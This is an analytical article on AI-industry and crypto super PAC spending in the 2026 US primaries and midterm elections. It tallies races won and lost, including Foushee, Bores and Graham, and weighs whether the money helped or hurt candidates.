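Allam may have been right. She would have won if about 600 of Foushee's voters had switched to her, which is one in every 200 people who voted. Advertising worth $1.6 million could plausibly have changed that many votes. Progressive groups had spent nearly $2 million supporting Allam, according to Fox News, while Foushee had $600,000 from a PAC unconnected to AI. Without the AI money, outside spending would have favored Allam by about three to one. But many other things could also have changed so close a result. Some people told The Intercept (2026) that more forceful campaigning by prominent progressives might have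 helped Allam.

The race also tested an attack on AI money. In February, Allam held an event against a proposed data center in the district and criticized Foushee's AI backers. The day before the primary, she released an ad attacking Foushee over support from a PAC tied to Anthropic, whose technology the US military had reportedly used in its strikes on Iran. The ad came too late to reach early voters. Foushee may have lost some votes to the attack, but she probably gained more from the $1.6 million. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) also concluded that the spending had likely helped her. Chris Cooper, a political scientist in North Carolina, told NOTUS that AI money was unlikely to become as toxic among Democrats as AIPAC's.

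Allam's word "bought" implied that Foushee would now serve the industry. In August, Foushee joined Greg Casar and Sara Jacobs of California in introducing a bill to tax the industry, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). The bill would tax large AI companies on either their AI revenue or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever was higher. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies often charge for. The tax rate would rise when unemployment rose. In Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), Foushee complained that workers were losing jobs while "executives and investors line their pockets".

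A tax on AI companies would presumably fall on Anthropic too, so the bill is some evidence against the crudest version of Allam's charge. The evidence isn't strong, because Republicans still controlled the House and the sponsors could not expect the bill to become law soon. Public First supported Foushee because it wanted stricter AI rules, so a better test of her independence would be a vote on those rules where she and the network disagreed.

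### One win and one loss in Illinois

Two weeks later, Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, Think Big, had mixed results in Illinois. It had supported two former members of Congress trying to return to the House, spending $1.1 million on Melissa Bean and somewhat more on Jesse Jackson Jr. Bean won her primary, and Jackson lost his to Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner.

The same donors backed Jackson and Bean, so the source of the money can't explain why only Jackson lost. He had pleaded guilty in a fraud scandal in 2013, which was an obvious weakness. Jobs and Democracy PAC also spent about $1 million attacking him, according to Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*. That offset most of Think Big's help. Bean had support from AIPAC's allies as well as Think Big, so it is hard to say which group's money helped her,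 if either did.

Voters who disliked technology money had no easy way to vote against it in Jackson's race. Miller, the winner, had also benefited from it, because the cryptocurrency network Fairshake had spent more than $800,000 attacking Robert Peters, another opponent.

The biggest failure in Illinois was crypto's alone, although the headline on Brown's report groups AI and crypto together as having "mostly lost" there. The crypto group Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Senate nomination. The AI group Leading the Future won one of its two main bets and lost the other.

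Neither AI super PAC responded to the Associated Press's questions about the results. Adam Green, who co-founded a group that works to elect progressives, complained that corporate money was making the candidates it supported look like "fearless progressives". The advertisements he objected to promised to fight Trump and rarely referred to the industries paying for them. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said people were wary of AI but "don't know what to think yet".

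### Bores and Lasher in New York

Alex Bores, who had more AI money behind him than any other candidate in the country, lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District on June 23. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts his support from super PACs that favor AI safety at $19 million, including money from groups outside the Public First network. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Micah Lasher, another state legislator, won with 39% of the vote. Bores finished second, a few thousand votes behind, and Jack Schlossberg was a distant third.

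In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. He had accepted no help from either network, but his win does not clearly show that voters rewarded him for refusing AI money. He was already expected to beat Bores, and he had a rich backer in the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who put $10 million into supporting him.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, thought Leading the Future's attacks had backfired. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the network got involved and that "the backlash from their push" had brought Bores close to winning. He also noticed that the network did not celebrate when Bores lost. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads the network, said only that it would keep backing supporters of a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

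Calvin's account is plausible, since the attacks made Bores nationally known and brought him donations. But candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn their names, and Bores also had $19 million of advertising supporting him, which the backlash helped pay for. Nobody can say how much of his rise came from the backlash and how much from the advertising.

Leading the Future achieved little on policy by defeating him, because Lasher co-sponsored the same AI safety law in the state legislature and supports a moratorium on data centers. Adam Kovacevich of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Public First had also fallen short, because it wanted to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Leading the Future may still have frightened other politicians, but the election result cannot show whether it did.

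### The AI groups' record in November

Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate on November 3 (Hallas, 2026, *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028*). Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina, lost to Democrat Annie Andrews the same night. AI super PACs had spent more to support Graham than any other candidate in a competitive general election, and Andrews had run advertisements calling her "Data Center Darline".

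Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts the figure at nearly $4.1 million and notes that some of it went to Graham's primary runoff, which she won.

By the morning after the election, news organizations had called twelve competitive races in which AI or crypto super PACs had spent money. White found that the side the super PACs supported had lost nine of them. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side, most of it crypto money. More than $64 million went to the Ohio Senate race, where Fairshake failed to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. White lists only crypto spending for that race, the Texas Senate race and Wisconsin's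 1st District.

The table shows AI money in the other nine races and excludes crypto money. It includes spending in primaries and spending against a candidate's opponent.

| Race | Candidate helped | AI money | Main source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.1 million | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | $1 million | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
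| Alabama 2nd | Rhett Marques (R) | $960,000 | Public First | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (R) | $810,000 | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st | Laurie Buckhout (R) | $509,000 | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Ashley Hinson (R) | $171,000 | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall (R) | $81,000 | Alliance for a Better Future | Lost |
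| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | $263,000 | Public First | Won |
| North Carolina 1st | Don Davis (D) | $612,000 | Guardrails Alliance | Won |
| Colorado 8th | Manny Rutinel (D) | $1.6 million | You Can Push Back and Public First | Won |

About $7.6 million of this AI money helped candidates who lost, and about $2.5 million helped candidates who won. AI groups therefore did badly in competitive races, but the $7.6 million was only about a tenth of the $74.7 million that AI and crypto groups together spent on the losing side.

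The results split almost entirely by party. Both Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. The exception, Ricketts, ran against an independent, so none of these Republicans beat a Democrat. Groups that favor stricter AI rules won three of their four races, while Leading the Future lost both of its own. This difference may reflect party rather than voters' views on regulation, because Leading the Future's candidates in these races were both Republicans, while two of the other side's three wins came from helping Democrats.

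Four races were still too close to call when White published her list. One was in Montana's 1st District, where Leading the Future had supported the Republican Aaron Flint. Another was for the Los Angeles seat held by Jimmy Gomez, one of the five Democrats whom advocates had asked to reject the network's endorsement.

Most candidates with AI support were in safe seats and won easily. White's *Election results* lists Josh Gottheimer and Ritchie Torres, both Democrats, among its first winners. Torres had received about $2.8 million from AI and crypto super PACs, nearly all of it for his primary. Leading the Future's affiliate supplied $1.1 million, so much of the rest presumably came from crypto groups. Both seats were safe, so a modest loss of support would not have changed either result.

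### How the super PACs keep score

Fairshake told a crypto newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, made a slightly different count, in which Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were already the clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The overall win rate is

(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 84 ÷ 92 ≈ 91%

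and the rate in competitive races, where money could matter, is

10 ÷ 18 ≈ 56%

The 91% figure mostly reflects Fairshake's choice of races. An extra $1 million, split evenly among 100 more candidates who were certain to win, would have raised its win rate to 96% without changing any results. Even the 56% is not impressive, because someone who picked sides in 18 two-candidate races by tossing a coin would get at least 10 right about two times in five.

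Fairshake's record looks worse when measured by spending. About half of the $154.5 million it spent supported candidates who lost. Most of its competitive wins came in primaries, and it lost three of its four competitive general elections. White argues that Fairshake now has less power over Congress because that power depended on lawmakers' fear of it. Brown's victory should reassure some of them. But he lost to the same network's spending in 2024, and a cautious lawmaker might remember that 2026 was an unusually good year for Democrats.

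Leading the Future had an even higher win rate than Fairshake in the primaries. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates it backed had won their primaries, two had yet to face voters and only Jackson had lost, according to CNBC. That is 96% of the primaries decided by then. Many of these candidates had other advantages. When the network announced $1.5 million for three Republicans after its early wins, Fox News noted that all three were running in reliably Republican districts and that Trump had already endorsed two of them.

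That month, Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt told Axios that the network was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". That is a reasonable goal for a group that wants allies in Congress and doesn't much care which party controls it. The network largely met that goal. Its safe-seat candidates will vote on AI bills, and may remember its support, whether or not its money helped elect them.

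Public First described the November results as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports. Public First's opponents did lose the race they spent the most on, but most of the Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost too. Marques, whom Public First had helped, was also defeated, which is hard to explain if the defeats of Graham and Buckhout were a judgment on the industry's opposition to regulation.

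In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. He had a reason to say so, because he had already distanced OpenAI from Leading the Future. Money can also fail to win elections without being toxic, if voters ignore the advertisements it buys.

### Why the losses don't prove that AI money was toxic

Some observers concluded that the money had backfired, as in the *In These Times* opinion article *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. But showing this would require evidence that the losing candidates would have done better without the money.

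Republicans without any reported AI money lost too. Ken Paxton lost the Texas Senate race, where White lists only crypto spending. Early figures in The Bench's *Election Night 2026* (2026) put the Democratic candidates' gains over the 2024 results at 25.5 points in the Texas Senate race and 21 points in the Kansas one. The Bench recruits and supports Democratic candidates, so it had an interest in making the gains look large, but Democrats won both seats. Trump carried South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024, so a swing as large as the one in Kansas would have been enough to defeat Graham even if AI groups had stayed out of the race.

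Rich donors outside the AI industry also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, reports that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Voters may have been tired of big money in general, or these donors may have lost because they were on the Republican side in a Democratic year.

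The super PACs' choice of races also distorts their record. A group that spends where a friendly candidate is at risk of losing will often back losers, even if its advertisements work. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, supported Republicans in four close Senate races, and all four lost, but it may have chosen them because they were vulnerable. Some of the sums were also tiny for a Senate race, and $81,000 is unlikely to have won or lost many votes across Kansas.

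Most voters had no easy way to tell that AI money was involved. By August, a library of ads from AI super PACs contained more than 175 ads, most of which did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

Alliance for a Better Future's advertisement in Kansas was an exception. It promoted AI and warned that politicians like Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders would try to regulate the technology "for their benefit". Marshall lost to Adam Hamilton, the state's first Democratic senator since before World War II. The result is consistent with Ocasio-Cortez's view of public opinion, though national conditions also strongly favored Democrats.

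Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day, Stan reports. Ballot measures are better evidence of opposition to data centers than candidates' results, because voters can answer a question about data centers without also choosing a party. But none of the measures was about campaign donations.

Democratic campaigns and allied groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). That is more than twice what the two main AI networks spent in the whole election cycle. According to Newsweek, the South Carolina advertisements portrayed Graham as Trump's puppet and as more interested in promoting a data center than in reducing living costs. The advertisements may have hurt her, but she might have faced similar attacks even if no AI super PAC had supported her.

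Newsweek also scored members of Congress on whether their votes and statements favored AI, but not on who donated to them. Of the 15 House Republicans who lost, 13 (87%) counted as AI "boosters". Without the same figure for Republicans who won, this doesn't show whether supporting AI hurt candidates. If 87% of the winners were also boosters, then boosters lost no more often than other Republicans.

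### Democrats with and without AI support

The best evidence on Ocasio-Cortez's claim would come from comparing Democrats backed by AI money with similar Democrats who were not, because the national swing toward Democrats would affect both groups about equally. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

A researcher could match candidates by how their districts voted in 2024, whether they were incumbents and how much money they raised themselves, and compare how much their margins changed. Even safe seats would be useful. If Gottheimer's and Torres's margins improved less than those of other Democrats in similar districts, AI support might have lost them votes even though they kept their seats. The comparison would be less reliable for close races, because White's list has only two Democrats with AI support in such races, and much of the AI money that helped them paid for attacks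 on their opponents.

The primaries provide a rougher test of whether AI support hurts candidates with Democratic voters. CNBC reported in July that Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and that all of them had won except Bores. By then, each network had lost only one of its own candidates, Jackson for Leading the Future and Bores for Public First. If AI support hurt candidates badly, more of them should have lost, although the networks' preference for likely winners makes their records look better.

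The rival network spent about $1 million attacking Jackson and $8 million attacking Bores. Both men had other problems, so the attacks may not have decided either race. But in the two primaries that the networks' candidates lost, AI money paid for attacks on them as well as support for them.
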